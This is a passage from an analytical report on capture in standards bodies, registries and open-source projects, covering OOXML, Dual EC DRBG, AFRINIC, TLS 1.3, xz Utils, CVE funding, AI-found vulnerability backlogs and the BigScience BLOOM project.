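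Membership changed during the vote on OOXML. *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reported that eleven countries became participating members at the last minute, which gave them a vote in the group where a draft needs a two-thirds majority. In Sweden, 23 new members appeared at the meeting that decided the country's vote, and the committee switched from scepticism to a clear yes. A campaign group opposed to the format counted about 20 Microsoft partners among them, according to Linux Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden*.

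The Swedish institute cancelled its vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. Microsoft conceded that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part. It said that the offer broke company policy and that Microsoft had withdrawn it.

The draft failed in September 2007, with only 53% of participating members in favor. National bodies had sent in 3,500 comments, which officials merged into about 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008. According to South Africa's standards body, delegates discussed only 67 of the 1,027 proposed responses. They settled most of the others in a single vote, a procedure they had approved 29 to 0 with two abstentions. Each country then had 30 days to change its position, without seeing a final text.

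This time 24 participating members voted for the format, eight voted against and nine abstained, as Mara (2008) reported in *Office Open XML Officially Approved as International Standard*. Abstentions don't count, so the format won 75% of the votes. It would have failed if three of its supporters had voted no. Norway's standards institute voted yes although most of its technical committee disagreed, and the committee's chair asked ISO to suspend the vote.

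Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against OOXML's approval. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces their letters and the reply from the heads of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. South Africa objected that multinationals could influence many national bodies at once and produce block voting. The heads replied that officials had followed the rules, and that national bodies had judged for themselves whether they had enough time and whether the text was ready. They recommended taking the appeals no further, and the appeals did not get the two-thirds support they needed from the governing boards.

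Microsoft's defenders had some good arguments. Apple, Intel, Novell and the British Library had worked on the Ecma version. IBM, which backed OpenDocument, lobbied hard against Microsoft's format. The American standards agency NIST voted in favour after the changes in Geneva, and there is no sign that anyone had packed its delegation.

The Swedish vote is the strongest evidence of attempted capture by Carpenter and Moss's tests, because the inflow, the offer and the change of result all fit together. But Sweden's vote did not count, and nobody has shown that similar recruitment decided the ballot as a whole. Any damage to the standard's purpose of letting many programs read and write the same documents is also hard to measure, though Microsoft's Office 2010 still saved files in the variant that ISO had intended for old documents.

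ISO fixed little. The heads of ISO and the IEC acknowledged that South Africa had made useful recommendations for the future, but the approval stood. In EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures*, the head of a Norwegian software firm says the underlying problem was that ISO did not regulate how a national body decides its vote.

### The random-number generator with a possible master key

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. In June 2006 NIST published four approved methods for generating them. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had designed one of the four, Dual EC DRBG.

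Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out which number somebody used is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. In each round it does two things:

- It multiplies Q by *s* and publishes most of the result as its random output.
- It multiplies P by *s* and derives the next secret from the result.

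The weakness depends on where P and Q came from. Suppose whoever chose them knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. In a toy version, *d* is 5 and the current secret is 7. The output reveals 7Q. Anyone who knows *d* can multiply this by 5 to get 35Q, which equals 7P, and 7P gives the next secret. That person can then predict everything the generator will produce. The real generator withholds 16 bits of each result, so an attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer little time. Other people can't tell from P and Q whether anyone knows *d*.

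The standard could therefore hide a trapdoor even though all its details were public. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q had come from. A colleague replied that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way that others could check, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In 2005 two cryptographers at the firm Certicom applied for a patent describing the trapdoor and ways to avoid it. Other researchers showed in 2006 that the output was slightly biased. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the trapdoor at a cryptography conference.

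These warnings failed for several reasons. The mathematics proved only that a master key could exist, and an honest designer could have picked Q at random and kept no record. Dual EC was far slower than the other three methods, so many experts assumed nobody would use it. NIST let implementers generate their own points, but products seeking federal certification had to use the NSA's. NIST also relied on the NSA for expertise, which made it awkward to suspect the agency.

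The security company RSA made Dual EC the default random number generator in its widely used software library in 2004. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included making Dual EC the default. RSA denied ever agreeing to weaken its products and said it had trusted the NSA and followed NIST's guidance.

In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that NSA memos appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. The memos also described the NSA becoming the sole editor of the international version. Within days, NIST advised everybody to stop using Dual EC, which it removed from the standard in 2015. The NSA has never said whether it held *d*. Its director of research, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for Dual EC after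 2007 was "regrettable", but defended its wider work on standards.

The design was dangerous even without the NSA's key. Juniper, which makes network equipment, disclosed in December 2015 that somebody had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's own Q with a different point in 2012, which would let whoever chose that point read traffic that customers believed was private.

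NIST denied that it would deliberately weaken a standard, and asked an outside panel that included the cryptographer Ron Rivest to review its work. The panel told it to hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA. In 2016 NIST published principles for developing standards, including openness and balance, and opened a worldwide competition to design encryption that could resist quantum computers. American law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

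Dual EC fits the definition of capture better than the file format does. The standard's purpose was clear, the change worked against that purpose, and the memos are evidence of intent. However, nobody outside the agency knows whether it read anyone's traffic this way, or whose.

### Africa's registry of internet addresses

AFRINIC allocates internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean and records who holds them. It is one of five regional registries, and its members are mostly network operators. It is a private company in Mauritius and lacks the legal immunity that treaty organisations have, as Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues (2026) explain in *AfriNIC*, a student study based on documents and nine interviews. IPv4 addresses, the older type, had run short elsewhere and had a market price, while AFRINIC still gave them out for modest fees to applicants who showed a need.

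Starting in 2013, AFRINIC allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the businessman Lu Heng. At $20 each, they would be worth about $126 million. In 2021 AFRINIC decided that the company had broken its agreement and tried to end its membership and reclaim the addresses. Cloud Innovation sued, and the court restored its membership. A further claim for damages led to a freeze on up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts, according to Techweez's *Afrinet Internet Registry Placed Under Receivership* (2023). The company sought at least nine injunctions, and a judge considered whether this was an abuse of process.

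The lawsuits also blocked elections, and AFRINIC had no board from 2022. In September 2023, at Cloud Innovation's request, the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver, an official who runs a company for the court, and told him to organise an election. An appeal on AFRINIC's behalf suspended the receivership for about a year. *Receiver restored* (2024), by Wilberforce Chambers, which represented Cloud Innovation, says the appeal failed because AFRINIC had no lawfully appointed director and needed an election.

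That election finally took place in June 2025. According to *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025), by ISPA, the South African association of internet providers, one party claimed on the day of in-person voting to hold powers of attorney for nearly half of all members. The update does not name the party. It also reports that one member arrived to find somebody else already voting in its name. The receiver annulled the election after protests from ISPA, the Mauritian government and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses and names worldwide. In July Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind AFRINIC up, and the prime minister gave the registry a legal status that protects it during an official investigation.

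The receiver changed the rules for the repeat election in September to require online voting and ban proxies. AFRINIC notified all of a member's listed contacts when somebody registered to vote on its behalf, and planned to publish the list of voters beforehand. This let the true member see a false claim and object before the count. Members elected eight directors.

The new board does not yet have full control. In March 2026 AFRINIC told members that Cloud Innovation was contesting the election, the end of the receivership and new allocations of addresses. In August the board needed the receiver's consent to name a chief executive, who starts on 1 January 2027, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026). CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, written by a critic of Cloud Innovation, cites an unnamed judge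 as saying that the petition to wind up the registry should return to court in February 2027.

The latest dispute is over an entry that appeared in the company register on 9 October 2026, listing Cloud Innovation as a member of AFRINIC. The receiver demanded its removal. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) sets out both positions. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 requiring AFRINIC to register it. AFRINIC relies on an oral ruling eight days later that called the company simply a "resource member", the class of ordinary address holders. The distinction matters because company law gives members rights, including votes on who runs the registry.

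Lu Heng argues that the company only used its rights. In CircleID's *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*, he points out that the court accepted its standing and appointed the receiver, and that the present board resulted from that process. He concedes that an earlier entry in the category reserved for directors was wrong. He holds that registries should keep records and not control what holders do with their addresses. BTW Media, whose coverage favours Cloud Innovation, adds that the June election was annulled without any court finding fraud.

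AFRINIC was already in trouble before the lawsuits. One academic told Barhoumi and colleagues that insiders had improperly allocated addresses and profited from them. Others blamed gaps in the bylaws and a chief executive's contract that expired without a successor. A judge also found in June 2025 that ICANN had no standing and was acting unreasonably when it sought to replace the committee that vetted candidates (Internet Governance Project, *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil*, 2025).

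Cloud Innovation kept the addresses while AFRINIC was paralysed, and it has opposed the allocations to other networks that the registry exists to make. This is at least obstruction for one member's benefit. But no one has shown that the company controlled AFRINIC's board, and a member may defend its property in court. Whether this was capture depends on how much of the litigation was a sincere defence, which the courts have not settled.

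### When the IETF said no

The TLS protocol encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. In older versions, a server could use one long-lived private key to unlock every connection. A bank could copy that key to its monitoring equipment, which read traffic inside the data centre to find malware, fraud and faults. But anyone who stole the key could also decrypt years of recorded traffic. TLS 1.3 removed this option and uses a temporary key for each connection.

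In September 2016 an association of large American financial firms asked the IETF's working group to keep the old method, because the firms had built their monitoring around it and regulators expected them to inspect their networks. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer, replied on the public mailing list that his view of the request was "no", and that the group was trying to build a more secure internet. In 2017 five engineers, one of them a former IETF chair, proposed letting a server in a data centre reuse a key. Opponents objected that browser users would not know, that governments could demand the same access, and that a bank could record the data on its own servers instead. A later draft required the browser's consent. At a meeting in London in March 2018, the chairs found no consensus to adopt the proposal, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 without it that August.

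The companies could also turn to ETSI, a European standards body whose members are mainly companies and other organisations. In October 2018 ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 in which the server reuses its key. An ordinary TLS 1.3 browser can connect to such a server without any change. ETSI called the variant eTLS, then renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected to the name. An American database of software vulnerabilities listed the loss of protection from reusing the key as a flaw.

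The companies' campaign was influence rather than capture, because they argued openly for something they needed and the IETF weighed their request. Comparing the campaign with Dual EC helps show which safeguards mattered.

Open membership can help a standards body resist capture. Anyone with an email address could object to the TLS proposals, and many cryptographers did. The smaller committees that handled Dual EC relied mainly on the design's author for expertise. But openness can also help an attacker, as when Sweden's standards institute let new members join days before a vote. Rough consensus gives newcomers less power at the IETF, although a large enough crowd could still make a minority view look like a consensus.

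*Public archives.* The financial firms had to state their reasons where everybody could read them, whereas the emails about Q in Dual EC became public only after 2013, through freedom of information requests. But readers may not understand what they see in a public archive. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote an IETF proposal to add more random data to TLS connections, which would have made attacks on Dual EC much faster. The draft expired without becoming a standard, but RSA built the feature into its software anyway, and researchers explained its significance only in 2014.

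The IETF's refusal had less effect because ETSI published a variant, which gave banks an official specification to follow. But the IETF's own standard stayed intact, and the variant had to carry a different name. For Dual EC, having several venues made things worse, because approval in one made it look more respectable in the others. ISO included it in a standard in 2005, and NIST and an American banking standards committee also considered it.

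A single comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to these safeguards and how much to timing. The TLS debate took place after the Snowden leaks, and after the IETF had declared in 2014 that mass surveillance was an attack its protocols should resist. The same engineers might have been less suspicious ten years earlier.

### Conditions the cases share

| | Office Open XML | Dual EC | AFRINIC | TLS 1.3 at the IETF |
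|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one party stood to gain | Sales to governments | Access to encrypted traffic | Millions of addresses | Cheaper monitoring |
| Route to influence | Late-joining members and the fast track | Writing the text | Lawsuits | Public drafts |
| What members could not see | Who had recruited new voters; the final text | Whether anyone knew *d* | Who really held the proxies | Little of importance |
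| Who reviewed complaints | ISO's and IEC's own leaders | NIST, which relied on the NSA | Courts, over several years | The open working group |

In all three suspected captures, one party gained far more than any single opponent lost, as the theory of unequal incentives predicts. The same was true in the TLS case, so large stakes alone did not produce capture. Each of the three bodies also had a weak point that the interested party could exploit without persuading most of the people affected. At ISO this was the membership of national committees, at NIST the dependence on one agency's experts, and at AFRINIC a company law that let a single member stop the whole organisation.

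Members of all three bodies also lacked a fact that would have changed the argument. NIST published the text, but members still didn't know how the author had chosen a number. AFRINIC's second election suggests that a repair can take little effort, since checking the voters and publishing a list of them fixed one weakness within three months.

Finally, objectors had no quick, independent body to hear their complaints. Four countries appealed to the boards of the organisations they were criticising. AFRINIC's disputes did reach independent courts, but the cases took years, and delay favoured the party that already held the addresses. France's nuclear regulator, by contrast, could halt ITER's welding within a year.

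The three suspected captures, like the projects that auditors choose, drew attention because something had gone wrong. Many bodies with the same weaknesses may never have been captured.

Case reports also cannot establish how often capture happens, because an undetected capture leaves no report. If researchers know of ten captured bodies, the true total is 20 if half of all captures come to light and 200 if one in twenty does, and nobody knows which figure is closer. The known cases are also skewed towards those in which the losing side included a government or companies such as Google and IBM, with money and lawyers to pursue the matter. Cryptographers publicly described the trapdoor in Dual EC in 2007, but evidence of intent emerged only when classified documents leaked six years later.

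## Shared open-source software: incidents and surveys of maintainers

Users of Dual EC could not find out how its author had chosen one number. Open-source software should be harder to capture, because anyone can read the code, and anyone who dislikes how a project's leaders behave can leave and develop their own copy (a fork). But reading code takes time, and maintainers often have little.

### How the Linux kernel project makes decisions

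Linux, the operating-system core, runs on most web servers and on Android phones. Its licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code under the same licence, but changing the official version requires permission. A maintainer is a programmer who looks after all or part of a project and usually has commit rights, the ability to put changes into an official copy.

If an engineer at Intel fixes a fault in a network driver, she emails the change to the driver's maintainer, who may ask for corrections before accepting it. He passes it to the maintainer of all the networking code, who sends it to Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux. More than 100 maintainers keep their own copies of the kernel, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity*, but normally only Torvalds merges their work into the main copy, which gives him design authority over the whole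 kernel.

The Linux kernel project could survive Linus Torvalds's departure. Another maintainer did his job for one release in 2018, and in January 2026 the developers drafted a procedure for choosing a successor. Slashdot's *Kernel Community Drafts a Plan For Replacing Linus Torvalds* describes a meeting that would choose one or more maintainers, with no successor named in advance.

Company employees write most of the changes to the Linux kernel, but the largest employer usually supplies only about a tenth of them. The Linux Foundation, a company-funded American non-profit that now also hosts protocols for AI agents, pays Torvalds under a contract it renewed in 2025. The foundation doesn't own the kernel, because contributors keep the copyright in what they write. A company would need the consent of thousands of people to put Linux under a more restrictive licence.

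Governments can still influence the project through the people who run it. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, Torvalds's deputy, deleted about a dozen people from the list of maintainers, most of them with Russian email addresses, and cited only "various compliance requirements". Torvalds refused to reverse the decision. Another senior developer then explained that the US restricted work with employees of companies on its sanctions list. In December a reader of the Linux news site LWN complained that maintainers had apparently heard the reasons at an invitation-only meeting, while the Linux Foundation's lawyers had still made no public statement (geert, 2024, *Public statement from LF Legal etc*).

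The removals don't fit the definition of capture well, because no participant gained control of the kernel. They show that an open project has something like a host country. American law mattered because the foundation and several leading maintainers, including Torvalds, are in the United States. The removed maintainers kept the right to copy the code, and Russia's digital ministry talked about building a separate Linux community. But developers make roughly 14,000 changes to the main kernel for each release, more than 200 a day, and a separate version would have to incorporate them or fall behind.

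### Heartbleed and xz Utils

OpenSSL is a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a mistake in OpenSSL that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. A German doctoral student had submitted the faulty code at the end of 2011, and one of the main developers had reviewed it without spotting the mistake. The code was public for two years before the disclosure.

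OpenSSL had one full-time developer, and its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. The foundation's income came mainly from consulting contracts, whose clients paid for the features they wanted rather than for checks on old code. Within weeks of the Heartbleed disclosure, about a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, pledged around $100,000 a year each for three years to a new fund at the Linux Foundation. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

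The companies had relied on OpenSSL for years and could easily have afforded this earlier, so Heartbleed is a clear case of the underinvestment that economists expect in shared goods. OpenSSL's developers also began requiring a second person to approve every change. The extra staff probably mattered more than that rule, because a second person had already approved the faulty code.

The xz Utils incident was a deliberate attack on a set of file-compression tools. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained the tools almost alone and without pay. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. The next year several accounts with no other history complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He later gave Jia Tan commit rights, and in 2023 Jia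 Tan began publishing releases.

In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release with hidden code that would have let an attacker into many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it on 29 March after he investigated why remote logins took half a second too long. The code had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few machines in everyday use. A script needed to activate it was in the packaged release but not in the public archive, so a careful reader of the archive would have missed it.

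xz comes closer to proven capture than the disputes at ISO and AFRINIC. Jia Tan gained control by the project's normal route, which is to do good work until the maintainer trusts you, and then used it against the project's users. The attack took more than two years of patient work, but the attacker had to persuade only one tired person. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or for whom they worked.

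Larger projects are harder for strangers to deceive. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent faulty changes to Linux to see whether maintainers would accept them. Linux's Technical Advisory Board reviewed the episode the next year and found that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the faulty changes. The experiment didn't test whether they would also do so if the changes came from a trusted maintainer.

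### Surveys of maintainers

Many other projects depend on one maintainer, as Collin's did. FOSSlife's *Most Open Source Software Maintainers Are Unpaid* reports that 44% of respondents to a late-2022 survey were the only maintainer of their project. Over 300 maintainers answered the survey, which was run by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers and sells assurances about their software to businesses. Tidelift surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024, and 60% of them received no pay, according to its *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. Lippert's *Many open source maintainers quit* adds that only about 12% could live on the work.

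Including Tidelift's own customers and partners affects these percentages. In the company's first survey, 46% of respondents were unpaid, but 27% were maintainers who partnered with Tidelift. Tidelift's *About half of maintainers get paid nothing for their work* reports that the unpaid share was 57% without them. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that 19% of respondents to the 2024 survey had income from Tidelift. Excluding them raises the unpaid share from 60% to about 74%.

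These samples may also contain too few company employees. The Linux Foundation and Harvard surveyed about 1,200 contributors in 2020 and found that employers paid about half of them for open-source work. Neither organisation drew a random sample of maintainers, because no list of them exists. Both estimates could be right about different groups, since companies tend to pay for work on large projects like Linux and leave the small libraries that other software depends on to volunteers.

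In Tidelift's late-2022 survey, reported in Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. The main reasons were competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). If these percentages cover only those who had quit or considered it, about a quarter of the whole sample cited burnout. Quitting one project also doesn't necessarily mean leaving open source.

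In a Tidelift survey, paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow recognised security practices. That doesn't show that pay improves security, because companies may choose to pay maintainers who are already careful. Tidelift also pays its partners partly to adopt such practices, so those contracts account for some of the link.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. The core developers had left 315 of them (16%), and new ones had taken over 128 of those (41%). Most of the newcomers stepped in because they used the software themselves, and they named difficulty in getting commit rights as a main obstacle. After the xz backdoor, maintainers have reason to hand over those rights more slowly, which may leave more projects without a maintainer.

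Foundations are supposed to make such handovers easier. The Apache Software Foundation puts new projects through a trial period that ends in graduation or retirement. *Sustainability Forecasting for Apache Incubator Projects* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used records of who worked and corresponded with whom to predict the outcome with more than 93% accuracy within eight months. But graduation means only that the foundation judged a project able to govern itself, which is a weaker result than lasting twenty years. The study also had no comparison group outside Apache, so it can't show whether joining a foundation helps.

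### One list of flaws with one payer

Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each publicly known software flaw, such as Heartbleed, a number so that programmers have a common name for it. More than 530 software companies, research groups and government agencies can assign these numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, its only federal sponsor.

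On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE Board that the programme's contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it within hours, for 11 months. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later denied that there had been a funding shortage and blamed "a contract administration issue". Even if he was right, the programme's users had depended on one office finishing its paperwork on time. Six weeks later the CVE Board (2025) was still collecting questions about funding to send to the sponsor.

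Free riding doesn't fully explain why the CVE programme had only one funder. Kent Landfield, a founding board member, told Inside Cybersecurity that other organisations had asked how they could help fund it. He and other board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to seek more stable funding and better governance. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*.

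CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say that CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget instead of competing for leftover money. At least one CVE board member has repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE has refused. The 24-member board is largely advisory, and MITRE makes the final decisions. The funding therefore looks safer than in 2025, but people who depend on the programme still can't check the contract's terms.

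Europe has responded mainly by taking a larger part in the existing system. In November 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained the right to supervise other organisations that assign CVE numbers. By August 2026 it supervised twenty, eight of which it had taken over from MITRE (Bada 2026, *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*). ENISA wants the same top-level status as CISA and MITRE. It also runs its own database of flaws, but this relies on CVE numbers.

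Two members of Congress proposed writing CVE into law, with a 15-member board that would set its policies and include foreign governments. The House never voted on the proposal. Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official, welcomed legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could stop the programme from adapting, for example by limiting who may sit on its board as AI companies join.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

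Adapting has become urgent because AI models now find flaws much faster than people did. O'Flaherty's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 new CVE entries for 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total had already reached 93,450 by 9 November.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its strongest models to search for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects for flaws itself and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

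| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog is normal, since patches take time and many reports are recent. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months.

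Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count by the security firm VulnCheck, with 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the counts differ because VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released. He also points out that VulnCheck sells data about flaws.

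Maintainers spend time on reports even when the reports are wrong. Outside firms checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found, and confirmed 94% of those they checked. But Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 reports by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Curl is only one project, too small a sample to contradict the 94% rate, which covers only checked findings.

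Since May, Anthropic has described people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck. AI may eventually do more of the repairs, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found that two models from mid-2026 seldom fully repaired any of six serious flaws without changing how the software behaved. A company with a strong model can now find flaws with little effort, but checking them still takes volunteers a lot of work. This work is an external cost in Buchanan and Tullock's sense, except that the volunteers had no vote on how many reports to expect.

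### When the right to fork prevents capture

A fork works best when one owner does something visible that most developers dislike. After Oracle acquired the office suite OpenOffice, many of the suite's developers left in 2010 to create LibreOffice, which became the more active project. In 2014 developers unhappy with one company's control of Node.js, a tool for running web software, started a rival version. The two groups reunited the next year under a foundation. In 2024 the company behind the database Redis made the software's licence more restrictive, and within days former contributors launched a fork with support from Amazon and Google. Redis restored an open-source licence a year later.

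In the last two cases the owner conceded after others had left, so the right to fork can put pressure on a project's owner as well as let people leave. It didn't protect users of xz, because people have little reason to fork a project when they trust its maintainer. A fork also can't provide the labour a project lacks. After Heartbleed, programmers started two forks of OpenSSL, one of them at Google, but most websites stayed with the original and relied on the new funding.

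Copying is also a poor remedy when a system is valuable because everyone uses the same one. Anybody could copy the CVE list, but if two bodies numbered new flaws separately, a hospital and its software supplier might not know whether they were discussing the same flaw. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security firm Bugcrowd, told Lyons of The Register that such "split-standards" would defeat the programme's purpose. This may be why ENISA chose to gain influence inside CVE.

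Trademarks also make it harder for contributors to leave a project. Oracle kept the OpenOffice name, so the developers who left had to win users under a new name, LibreOffice, and many people kept downloading OpenOffice because they recognised it. If a foundation holds the trademark for all the contributors, no single company has this advantage.

When one company employs most of a project's maintainers, a fork (a separately maintained copy) can be nearly worthless even though the code is free. Suppose 16 of a project's 20 maintainers work for one company, and each can review ten changes a week. If the other four leave and start a fork, they can review 40 changes a week, while the original project can still review 160. The fork will fall behind unless another employer hires more people to work on it, which is how the Redis fork survived.

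Servers, data and contracts can also tie users to one company. Android's basic code is open, but most phone makers also want Google's app store. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for making manufacturers who wanted its apps promise not to sell phones running versions of Android it hadn't approved. An EU court later reduced the fine slightly but upheld that finding. Amazon could afford to build its own version of Android and its own app store, but few other companies could. Similarly, anyone can copy an open AI model, but few can afford to retrain one.

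## AI models and AI tests built by several countries or organisations

Few organisations can afford to train a large AI model, so researchers who want to build one together usually start by finding someone with a supercomputer. Whoever supplies the computing power then has influence over the project, whatever its voting rules are.

### BLOOM and its volunteers

In late 2020, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, began discussing a joint project with managers of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. At the time, companies trained most large language models and let few outsiders examine them. The resulting project, BigScience, won a public grant of computing time on Jean Zay and invited researchers from anywhere to help build a model called BLOOM.

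More than 1,200 people registered for the BigScience project. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a paper by participants, reports that direct contributions to the finished products could be traced to only 365 of them. Those whose location was known lived in 38 countries. Members formed 30 working groups on subjects such as training data, model design and law, and the groups' chairs held a call every two weeks. The groups decided by consensus, which meant answering the concerns of anyone directly affected or with relevant expertise before moving on.

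The supercomputer's schedule made this method hard to follow. Ideally, members would have agreed on rules for handling data, then chosen their sources, then cleaned and analysed the text. Instead, they did much of this work at the same time, because the machine was available only for a fixed period. When the groups could not meet a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without that help.

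Hugging Face also had formal power. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 12 and 45 people worked on BigScience full-time, that only the company dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that its chief scientific officer could make the final decision. BigScience therefore had a design authority as well as a consensus rule. Hugging Face led the project without capturing it, since it used its position to finish the open, multilingual model that everyone had signed up to build.

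BigScience never became a legal entity. Company engineers could join as individuals without asking their managers for formal approval, although firms with cautious lawyers found it harder to take part. The project could not pay contributors or buy a licence for a dataset.

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training took about three and a half months on 384 chips. One or two chips failed each week, and spare machines took over. The model had 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and its training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience released the model in July 2022, 14 months after the project's opening event.

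Le Scao and colleagues found BLOOM competitive on a wide range of tests, especially after further training on specific tasks. But when Stanford researchers compared 30 models later that year, mostly in English, BLOOM scored below OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, which were almost the same size. Its builders had spread their training text over many languages and had too little text overall. While BLOOM was in training, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that a model needs about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. BLOOM was trained on 366 billion tokens, or about two per parameter, and the team could add only 25 billion of these after learning of DeepMind's result. GPT-3 was also trained on too little text, so joint governance does not explain the shortage.

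### What became of the project

BigScience held its last workshop in May 2022. By early 2023 its members were still working together, but less intensely, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023). Some started new projects, including BigCode, which builds models for programming, but nobody kept improving BLOOM.

Programmers can repair Linux a few lines at a time for decades, but making a language model much better usually means training a new one, which requires another grant. Research that Linåker and colleagues cite found that developers work intensely with a new model and then switch to a newer one. A finished model is therefore more like a satellite, which is eventually replaced, than like shared software, which is continually repaired, so BLOOM's short life does not show that BigScience failed.

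Akiki and colleagues surveyed participants at the end of the project. Only 24 people replied, about 2% of those registered, and satisfied members were probably more likely to do so. Almost 70% of respondents would have joined a follow-up project, and most suggestions for next time were for more steering, more funding or an earlier chance to join. A developer from EleutherAI, another volunteer group, was more critical, telling Linåker and colleagues that committees reach compromise rather than agreement and that BigScience's way of working took a great deal of time.

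### Who decides in 14 open projects

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They started from the 250 most downloaded models in one category on Hugging Face's website, then chose projects of different kinds. They found five ways of organising the work.

| Type of project | Example | Who decides | How outsiders take part |
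|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | The company | Mostly by adapting the released model |
| One research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute | Mostly through contracts |
| Several institutions | OpenGPT-X in Germany | The partners, under a joint agreement | Each partner does the work assigned to it |
| Non-profit with volunteers | EleutherAI's Pythia | Core staff | Volunteers propose and lead some projects |
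| Company with volunteers | BigScience | Working groups, with the company as last resort | Anyone can join a group |

The single institutes were less independent than the table suggests, because they relied on partners and donors who gained informal influence. AI Singapore belongs to a university, so its staff had to negotiate what each partner would contribute. One of its developers said that many partners did much more than their contracts required.

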